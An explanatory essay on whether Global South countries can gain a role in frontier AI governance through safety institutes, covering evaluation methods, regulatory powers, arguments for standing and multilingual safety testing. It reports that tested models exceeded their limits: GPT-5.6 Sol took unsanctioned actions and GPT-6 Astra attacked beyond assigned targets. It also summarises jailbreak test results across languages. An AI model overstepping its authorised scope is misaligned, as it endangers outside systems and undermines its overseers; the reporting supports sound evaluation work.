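# Can Global South countries gain a real role in frontier AI governance through their own safety institutes?

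## What do AI safety institutes do, and what would count as a real role?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Canada and others followed, and some institutes have since replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or "standards". They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One such model can write software, explain a laboratory method and draft a government letter, so its uses are hard to list in advance.

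Few companies build frontier AI models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) attributes the majority of the most advanced ones to firms headquartered in the United States and China. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their best models on their own servers, so an outsider needs the company's permission to test one before release. Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough computing power, test without permission.

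Global South is a loose term for Latin America, Africa and developing Asia. It groups India, whose government has budgeted about 1.25 billion dollars for a national AI mission, with countries that have barely begun to plan for AI. Authors also disagree about which countries it covers. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) uses it for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and acknowledges the term's limitations. That definition includes Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, and excludes China, which builds its own frontier models.

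### How one evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. After its first year of work, Britain's AI Security Institute described its procedure in some detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Institute staff first ask who might cause harm, which AI capability would help them, and what stands in their way today. To test whether a model could help someone with little training attack a power grid, they should ask it the kind of questions such a person would ask. The opening agenda of Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, models that act autonomously, and the strength of model safeguards. Ministers took bias and freedom of speech out of the institute's remit when they renamed it in February 2025, according to Kore and Dhawan in *The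 Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

Most of what remains is model risk, the danger from what a model can do wherever it is used. Deployment risk, which comes from how people use a model in a particular language, institution or society, gets much less attention. The British institute tests some models after release as well as before, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard go too far when they argue that the institutes have no mandate to monitor anything after deployment. But they are right that the institutes have no mandate to check how a ministry's benefits system treats the people it scores, which is a different job from testing a released model.

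The institute next needs access to models. It cannot test every model, so it picks those likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It wants the developer to provide the version that the public will get, a second version not trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch model safeguards on and off, and conversations with the engineers who know the model best. The company provides all of this by agreement. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under such agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

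Because the time before a release is short, staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the human or machine baselines and even a draft of the report before the model arrives. Testing then proceeds in tiers:

- Automated question sets and tasks take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If the scores suggest a worrying jump, staff spend another one to two weeks on tailored prompts, new ways around the model safeguards, and close reading of individual answers.
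- For the most serious cases, outside specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model, and researchers may compare people who use it with people who have only a search engine. This can take several weeks.

The institute said it was working towards the tiers, and it admitted that a light test may miss what a heavier one would have caught. A low score can also mean that the testers failed to find the right prompt.

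For example, Digital Today reported on a cyber test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to break into a simulated company network in 32 stages, work that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all the stages unaided in two of ten attempts. In a separate simulation of industrial control systems, no model from any developer succeeded. Both tests took place in laboratory conditions, and the result does not carry over directly to the version available to the public.

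Such tests carry risks. When the institute tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it turned off the filters that normally block cyber misuse to measure the model's underlying capability. It also gave the model live internet access so that it could fetch tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the model could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how it could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The AI Security Institute published an incident report and, on 1 October 2026, an account of the security changes it had made and the work still to do. Any new institute that wants to run such tests will need secure facilities as well as skilled people.

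The institute sends its findings to the developer, before release if time allows, and the developer may fix a weakness the testers found. Ministers and security officials use the findings to prepare, and the public sees a selection of them. The institute gives its feedback without warranty and does not declare a system safe.

If the result is bad, what happens next depends mostly on the company. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework sets both this threshold and the requirement for stronger protections before release. OpenAI released the model two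 days after the announcement, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a shorter document, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the added protections.

The British institute had tested Astra too. On 4 September, Futurum Group's analyst note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* cited the institute's finding that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned targets even when testers had made the limits explicit. In some runs it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. The institute's post of 28 September added that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated and OpenAI had strengthened its protections, so these findings don't prove that the release was a mistake, but OpenAI itself judged whether those protections were enough.

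### Institutes and regulators

An institute like Britain's can give advice but lacks a regulator's power to compel. In November 2026, the Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would continue to supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks the country should accept.

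These are recommendations. When the UK government announced its own plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that they contained no new regulatory power and placed no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The United States is no further along at federal level. The commitment that the White House and leading AI companies released in autumn 2026 is voluntary self-regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. In California, a panel of experts has proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, but the proposal is a blueprint for legislation that lawmakers have yet to take up (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The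 European Union comes closest to joining the two functions, because its AI safety unit is part of the AI Office, which is responsible for implementing the EU's AI Act.

One argument for keeping safety institutes separate from regulators is that institutes can change their methods quickly and work closely with developers, which Kore and Dhawan note is harder for a body with fixed legal procedures. They also report a worry that governments may use institutes to postpone or replace stricter rules. In addition, a tester who needs a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. Rif Saurous of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. A government institute does not depend on the companies for income, as a hired auditor might, but without legal powers it still needs their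 permission.

### From Bletchley to the International Network

Safety institutes have relied on companies' goodwill from the beginning. In April 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers launched at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Before the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised Britain access to their latest models before release. Half a year later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* observed that most governments had not chosen binding rules for advanced AI, with the European Union and China as notable exceptions. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that a public institute was needed because companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and because only governments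 could run tests that required secret knowledge about national security.

The United States announced its institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Japan followed early in 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link the institutes, and ten members first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

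Two of the International Network's own publications, the government announcement of December 2025 and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026), list the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing in July 2026 and still using the network's old name, count eleven. They place only Kenya and Singapore in the Global South, which is correct under their regional definition. Under a definition based on income, only Kenya would count.

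No country in Latin America or South Asia is a member on either count. Having an institute does not by itself make a country a member. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, includes India, Brazil and China in its survey of existing and planned institutes, and none of the three is a member.

### Four degrees of influence

A "role" can mean anything from receiving a briefing to holding a veto, so it helps to distinguish the things a country might be able to do.

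| Degree of influence | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Officials learn of a model's risks from its developer or from another government | They receive findings in time to prepare banks, hospitals or police |
| Supplying evidence that others use | The country's findings enter somebody else's decision | A developer repairs a fault, or a foreign regulator relies on the result |
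| Helping to write standards | Its experts shape the methods or thresholds that other testers apply | Their proposals survive into shared guidance |
| Delaying or attaching conditions | The country can hold up a release or deployment, or set terms for it | A company changes its timetable or its product because it has to |

A country need not reach these levels in order. A health ministry with no AI testers can still have power over a deployment, because it can refuse to buy a diagnostic system until the vendor meets its terms. Power over a release, the developer's decision to make a model available at all, is much rarer.

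At a minimum, a country has a real role when its evidence changes what somebody else does. This is a modest threshold that requires no legal authority over the developer. Being informed doesn't meet it, because it leaves the decision entirely to others.

Writing standards looks like a bigger role, but its value depends on whose drafts prevail. The International Network finished its first guidance in July 2026. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. Singapore's institute wrote a companion piece on testing whole AI systems rather than the model alone, so a small member can add a topic to the agenda. But the American institute said that the preliminary consensus from an earlier round of talks reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would continue to advocate for US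 interests in the group (NIST, 2026). The guidance also isn't binding until a regulator, buyer or developer adopts it.

Britain does well on most of this scale. It receives models and findings that few other governments see. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its institute found dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, and that several other national institutes use Inspect, its free testing software. Britain also coordinates the International Network, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that it will soon publish proposals for international technical standards.

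The British institute cannot delay a release or attach conditions to one, and it still could not under the Commons committee's plan, which would give that power to the new regulator. Such power does not always come from a statute. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access after 17 days.

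## Why should countries that do not build frontier AI help oversee it?

When the White House kept new models from Britain's institute for 17 days, Britain lost access that companies had agreed to provide. Most governments have no such agreement. If they want to help oversee frontier AI, they need another basis for their standing. Standing here means a recognised claim to take part in a decision, which is different from the power to influence it.

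Politicians and campaigners argue, often in the same speech, that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, that countries that host and supply the industry have earned a say, and that rules that leave out most of the world will fail. These three arguments rest on different premises and justify rather different roles.

### The argument from being affected

On 24 September 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly that, since AI will reach every country, it "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, quote her alongside ten other governments. Spelled out, her reasoning runs like this:

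1. People whom a decision exposes to serious risk should have a say in it.
2. Decisions about frontier AI expose people in the Global South to serious risk.
3. The bodies that make or oversee those decisions give them no say.

The opening premise rests on what philosophers call the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin gave its best-known defence in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He asked who should take part in a democratic decision, which a vote can't settle because somebody must first decide who votes. National borders are a poor guide, since many of them are accidents of history. Goodin argued that neighbours should decide things together because their interests are entangled, and that the same reasoning extends membership to everyone whose interests are affected, even across borders.

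Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until the group has made it, so a cautious rule has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Goodin accepted that this means giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. He treated it as an ideal and considered fallbacks, including compensating outsiders.

Critics take that result as a reason to drop the principle. Robert Nozick had already attacked the underlying idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of a woman who has several suitors. Her choice may change each man's life, yet none of them gets a vote on it. David Miller objected in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that democracy depends on trust and shared understanding, which a new group formed for each decision would lack.

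Nozick's example weakens the premise less than it first appears to, because a suitor has no right to be chosen, whereas a bank's customers do have a right not to have their accounts emptied. The premise is easier to defend if it covers exposure to serious and wrongful harm rather than any effect at all. That still gives too many people a claim, because a model released online could harm people in any country, including rich ones. One answer is Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's argument in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should match their stake in it. On that view, the Global South has a special claim only if its stake is unusually large.

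Mottley's version is more modest. She spoke of states having an opportunity to shape the rules, not of individuals having a veto over single releases. The UN has 193 member states, which is a large but workable number.

#### Is the Global South more exposed?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found in its preliminary report that AI risks fall unevenly across populations and countries. It described the Global South as "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse because countries there have less capacity to withstand and limit harm.

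This finding is about coping, and the panel supports it with a single reference. The panel acknowledges that the evidence on how much harm people have actually suffered comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. It also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. That harm is grave, but people can inflict it with ordinary apps, and testing the newest frontier model before release would not stop them.

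Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, the specialists who help them cope after a cyberattack or similar failure, while low-income countries have six. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that he took the numbers from the World Development Report 2026. Part of the gap exists because there are far more high-income countries than low-income ones, but it is still enormous. The comparison describes the poorest states rather than the Global South as a whole, since the World Bank's low-income group leaves out India, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya.

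The evidence therefore supports the claim that people in the Global South face serious risk and that the poorest countries are badly placed to deal with it. It doesn't yet show that frontier models harm people there more than people elsewhere. An argument from proportional stakes depends on that stronger claim, though Mottley's argument does not.

#### Do present bodies leave them out?

People who argue that countries that do not build frontier AI should help oversee it usually cite a count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The scientific panel repeats this figure in the present tense and credits the UN's trade and development body, but the count goes back to *Governing AI for Humanity*, published by the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024.

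The advisory body picked seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted the states that had joined each. They were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 (both 2019), a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations (2023 and 2024), and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. The G7 members had joined all seven. The 118 states that had joined none were spread across the UN's regional groups as follows.

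| UN regional group | States in none of the seven initiatives | States in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The pattern is stark, but it partly reflects the choice of sample. Only G7 members could be party to a G7 statement. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions and purely regional agreements. It did include the G20 principles, so the 118 countries cannot include G20 members such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Absence also does not always mean exclusion. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues), a paper by young campaigners from the Encode network, suggests that countries missed the safety summits because they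 had no invitation, lacked the staff and money to contribute, or saw little on the agenda that concerned them.

The number is also out of date. In July 2026 the UN opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at which every government has an equal seat, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had not joined discussions on the subject before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Chesterman (2026), who was the advisory body's principal researcher, is more careful than most who use the number, and presents it in *Architecture Without an Architect?* as an estimate from 2024.

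A bigger difficulty is that none of these initiatives decides whether a company may release a model. Companies decide that themselves, as the previous section described with GPT-6 Astra. Canada and Italy joined all seven initiatives, but this gave them no vote on releases. Present bodies therefore give people in the Global South no say over the decisions that create the risk, but they give hardly anyone else a say either. Britain's advantage comes from its agreements with companies and from having staff who can use the access those agreements provide, and another seat at a summit that writes declarations would supply neither.

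#### A say, or something less?

People affected by a decision may be entitled only to a warning beforehand or compensation afterwards, not to a share in control. Mottley has backed two remedies of this kind, which Barbados could have without taking part in pre-release tests. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, she was asked what should happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. UA.News reports that she favoured holding the laboratory behind the model accountable, and agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to models urgently.

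Compensation might be enough for a hacked bank, provided Barbados could establish which model was responsible and collect from a company abroad. It would not be enough if the attack stopped payments across the country for weeks, or if people died. The harder a harm is to reverse, the less compensation can replace a say in advance. The argument that affected countries should have a say is therefore strongest for the most severe risks. For those risks, it supports a role in setting thresholds and safeguards, but not a veto for each government over each release.

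Governments may not speak for the people at risk. Before the July dialogue, organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from every region, but people chose whether to write, so the results are weak evidence about any one country. They suggest that a ministry may want chips and training more than protection for its citizens. Some ministries are also part of the danger. The scientific panel found that AI in surveillance systems has made it easier to monitor and control whole populations, and a government that films its opponents can't be relied on to protect their privacy.

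This objection applies to rich governments too, and few people conclude that the United States should lose its standing because its agencies conduct surveillance. But it does affect how a country uses its standing. People at risk have more reason to trust a body that publishes its findings, answers to someone other than the interior ministry, and lets outsiders question its priorities.

### The argument from hosting and supplying

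A state has legal authority over what happens on its territory, including in data centres, so it may set terms for companies that run AI there. This argument requires no theory of democracy, but how much oversight it justifies depends on what the data centres are used for.

Training a frontier model occupies a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months. The company can then run the finished model from many sites, some of them much smaller. A state that hosts the training could, in principle, inspect or halt it before the model is finished. If a state only hosts sites that run the model, it can demand records or shut down the service on its own soil, but by then the model is already on the market, and the company may be able to serve the same customers from another country.

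In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%, according to the scientific panel. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) estimates that the United States has almost half of all data centres, counting those of any size or purpose.

These figures don't separate training from running, but model counts give a good indication of where training happens. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States and China clearly train frontier models as well as run them. A typical data centre in Africa or Latin America is more likely to run models trained elsewhere, or to store data and have nothing to do with frontier AI. A government that wants to claim a role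 in oversight because it hosts data centres should first find out what they are used for.

Giving countries a say in proportion to what they host would also have an awkward consequence, because the United States would be entitled to a three-quarters say.

Hosting data centres does bring local burdens. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists the threat that data centres pose to water supplies among the environmental risks of AI. A community that loses water to a data centre has a strong claim to a say in where it is built and how much water it may use. A planning authority or water regulator can act on that claim without knowing anything about the AI models the data centre runs.

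A supplier country's claim to a role rests on what it contributes to AI instead of on legal authority. The advisory body noted that the raw materials of AI, from critical minerals to training data, come from all over the world. At the UN in September, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo connected AI infrastructure with minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister tied Africa's stake in the rules to the continent's mineral wealth. People in poorer countries also do much of the work of labelling data and screening out abuse. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which were used to train a filter to recognise them.

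Suppliers are usually paid for what they contribute to a product but get no role in overseeing it. Chile sells copper to carmakers and has no part in approving their cars. If the price is unfair or the work is harmful, the obvious remedies are higher royalties, better wages and safer conditions. South Africa's minister asked for something similar when he called for more minerals to be processed on the continent. The Kenyan workers have a better case for a role in oversight than the mine owners, since their labels helped determine what a model would refuse to write, while the company alone wrote the rules the workers applied. But this is a claim for workers to be heard by their employer's client, and a government would need a further argument to claim a role for itself.

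Countries might also use minerals, land or electricity as leverage. That could make a company listen, but it would not give them a right to help oversee frontier AI, because the same leverage would work equally well for a government with no just claim.

### The argument from effectiveness

The remaining argument appeals to the self-interest of the countries that build AI. The risks cross borders, and companies and criminals can move to places where the rules are weak. Governments that had no part in writing the rules also have less reason to enforce them. The countries that build AI therefore need other countries to cooperate, whatever they think about fairness.

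Podar and colleagues compare weak rules in one region to a hole in a bucket, and give two examples. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws, until governments adopted the Basel Convention to control the trade. In 2008, Chinese producers sold milk and infant formula contaminated with melamine, a toxic chemical. The contamination affected more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries across Africa, Latin America and Asia to impose bans.

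Both cases are precedents for a right to refuse a product, which is narrower than a share in oversight. The Basel Convention requires an exporter to obtain the consent of the country receiving the waste, but it doesn't let that country supervise the factory that produced it. In the milk scandal, the failure occurred in the producing country, and importers protected themselves by blocking imports. A right to refuse is harder to enforce against AI software that people reach over the internet, which gives importing countries a reason to want more than the Basel Convention gave them.

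If only the countries that build frontier AI agreed on rules for training, probably little training would move elsewhere to escape them at present. The developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and the scientific panel notes that single firms hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps in making advanced chips. Chesterman warns that companies look for permissive jurisdictions, but also notes that states keep formidable powers over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. If the United States and China agreed on limits for training and enforced them, they could cover most frontier training without the agreement of countries such as Kenya or Brazil.

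Frontier AI can be misused from countries that do not build it. A skilled user can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. A criminal in a country with no response team can then use the model to attack a bank in a country with fifty such teams. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that rules made by single countries struggle to constrain AI at all, though no country can escape its effects. The conference is Chinese-led and its report recommends a system centred on the UN, so it has a stake in that conclusion. Its argument is still persuasive for misuse, incident reporting and open-weight models.

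It's less certain that governments enforce rules more willingly if they helped write them. Podar and colleagues cite the Global Compact for Migration, a 2018 UN agreement, as evidence that agreements need broad support. But nearly every government had the chance to negotiate that text, and several rejected it anyway, including the United States, Hungary and Australia. A seat in the negotiations may help win a government's support but doesn't guarantee it.

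An argument from effectiveness also gives these countries little security, because it justifies including a state only while its absence causes problems. If the builders of frontier AI could solve those problems another way, such as through tighter control over chips, the argument would no longer support including a small country like Barbados, even though its people would be as exposed as before. Its prime minister is therefore right to argue that Barbados should have a say because it is affected.

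### Does standing require an institute?

A government can use much of this standing without testing any models. Its diplomats can negotiate rules, its courts can hear claims against a developer, and its central bank can require banks to report AI incidents. A country with no incident response team may well do better to fund one before funding a laboratory to evaluate frontier models.

A safety institute can give a country's delegates the technical expertise they need to help shape AI standards. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" shaped by others, as quoted in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. To improve a draft standard, a delegation needs someone who can tell whether the proposed test measures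 what it is supposed to. Without its own testers, it has to trust the developer or another government. The scientific panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Those testers needn't work for a national institute. The panel suggests national institutes, regional institutes and technical secondments, in which specialists work temporarily for a regulator, but it says only that these "may help". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown wanted stronger institutions in the Global South and shared regional pools of computing power. Even Podar and colleagues, who put safety institutes at the top of their list, first want a six-month study of the obstacles.

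A small state could also rely on other countries' test results. If Britain's institute finds that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that finding also holds in Barbados. Foreign results are less useful for questions that foreign testers have no reason to ask, such as how the model behaves in local languages, clinics and payment systems.

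## What can local testing find that institutes in London or Washington miss?

Testers in London or Washington have little reason to check how an AI system behaves in a clinic in northern Ethiopia. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) argues that this leaves a category of danger unmeasured. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

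She separates model risk, which comes from what a system can do, from deployment risk, which comes from where and how people use it. Her examples of deployment risk include a credit score that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare office that offers no appeal. She writes that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm in another country because the institutions and people around it are different.

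### How a translator can pass its tests and still fail

One of Orembo's examples is a medical translation system that fails in a language it was never tested in. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that translates doctors' instructions for patients. The tool does well in the company's tests on medical text in English, French and Spanish. A safety institute has also tested the underlying model and found that it refuses to help with nerve agents. Both results are correct, but neither test covered Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in northern Ethiopia and Eritrea. Then a hospital in northern Ethiopia starts using the tool for patients who speak Tigrinya.

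Translation software has made dangerous mistakes in Tigrinya. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists cases in which it turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A patient who reads that his drip contains insecticide may well pull it out. The panel, which took these cases from a 2025 conference paper by Nigatu and colleagues, doesn't name the software or say how often such errors occur, so the cases are poor evidence about today's frontier models. But they do show that a fluent translation can contain a potentially fatal error.

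To catch such errors, testers would collect sentences the hospital uses about doses, allergies and consent. Clinicians who speak Tigrinya would then read the translations and rank the mistakes by how much harm they could do, since a clumsy verb matters much less than the wrong drug. An institute in London could do this if it hired the right people.

The testers would also need to visit the ward. A translation tool may be safe where a bilingual nurse checks each translation, but dangerous in a hospital that bought it because no such nurse was available. For this reason, the scientific panel recommends that evaluators test the whole deployed system, including its users and surroundings, not just the model.

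A local institute's findings won't protect patients unless a ministry or hospital can withdraw the tool. Orembo points out that many safety rules assume working courts, strong data protection authorities and a press that exposes failures. Where these are weak, a transparency report may change nothing.

### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network has run several joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot on a single model in November 2024. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), described it as a "proof-of-concept". Another exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercise most relevant to local testing covered ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies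 for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

Nine of the International Network's ten members took part, all except the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders. The institutes checked translations into nine languages, and each scored answers in one to three of them. France and the European Union shared in this work, and some teams had more specific tasks.

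| Team | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the scoring guide and analysed the results |
| Japan | Helped lead, and repeated the Japanese tests on a slightly different computing set-up |
| United Kingdom | Helped lead |
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin tests on a slightly different computing set-up |
| Canada | Assessed the Cantonese answers |
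| South Korea | Assessed the Korean answers |
| Kenya | Assessed the Kiswahili answers |

The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2. They started with 699 prompts in English. Of these, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models could distinguish them from harmful ones. Translation into the other languages produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although for a few languages only part of the set was translated.

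A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then judged the answers too, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model.

In the tests, an average of 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards tended to be a little weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which the English and Korean answers differed in content. In 98 of them, the attack worked only in Korean, and in 29 it worked only in English.

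The weak results were not confined to languages of the Global South. Japanese and Korean were among the weakest languages on jailbreaking, even though Japan and South Korea are rich countries with their own institutes. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The AI judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%). That rate was above 5% in six languages, but not in Kiswahili.

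Kiswahili did stand out for the gap between the two models' results, which was as much as 31 percentage points in some categories. Kenya's team also described failures that an average score would hide. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or addressed a different one. Sometimes a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. One answer opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the AI judge recorded that the model had not refused.

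Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative, which is fair, since they report one run per language and had few people to check the scores. Translated prompts also carried over details from elsewhere, such as Japanese celebrities. The first results came out in February 2025, so they are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The scientific panel reports that models still give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, but the safety study it cites dates from 2024. The panel also finds, from newer evidence, that the gap in general performance between dominant and under-represented languages is not narrowing.

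### What auditors found in systems already in use

Many of the systems that decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment are ordinary statistical models rather than frontier AI, and few outsiders examine them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for independent evaluations of deployed systems across the Global South and found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in a low count, because they publish through Eticas, which conducts such audits, and they want funders to require more of them. But even if they missed half of the published evaluations, the total would be fewer than forty.

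Their most revealing case is a child-welfare system in a Latin American country they do not name. The system uses 280 variables to score children's risk, and the data cover 3.9 million children. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020 and found four faults that it has since met elsewhere:

- Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. The model really predicted whether the authorities would place the child in a programme that separates children from their families, which the developers had chosen because it was the easiest thing to predict.
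- The advertised accuracy figure was misleading.
- The model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of its training data.
- Indigenous children received higher scores than others even though the developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model.

Only about 3 children in every 1,000 were separated from their families. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that scale measures how well a model ranks all children, and nearly all of them were never at risk. The system raised an alert for the top 5% of scores and flagged 73% of the children who were later separated. Among 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000. About 300 would be separated, and the alerts would include roughly 219 of them and miss 81. A caseworker who heard that the system was "94% accurate" might overlook those 81, and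 might not realise that more than nine in ten alerts concerned children who would stay with their families.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors assume the system is still running.

A published audit from Brazil gives a similar reason to test on local records. It examined Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, Eticas found that 67.9% of the system's high-risk predictions were correct for men aged 18 to 39, but only 39.3% for women of the same age. The system also missed deterioration disproportionately often in younger women. An average across all patients would not show these differences.

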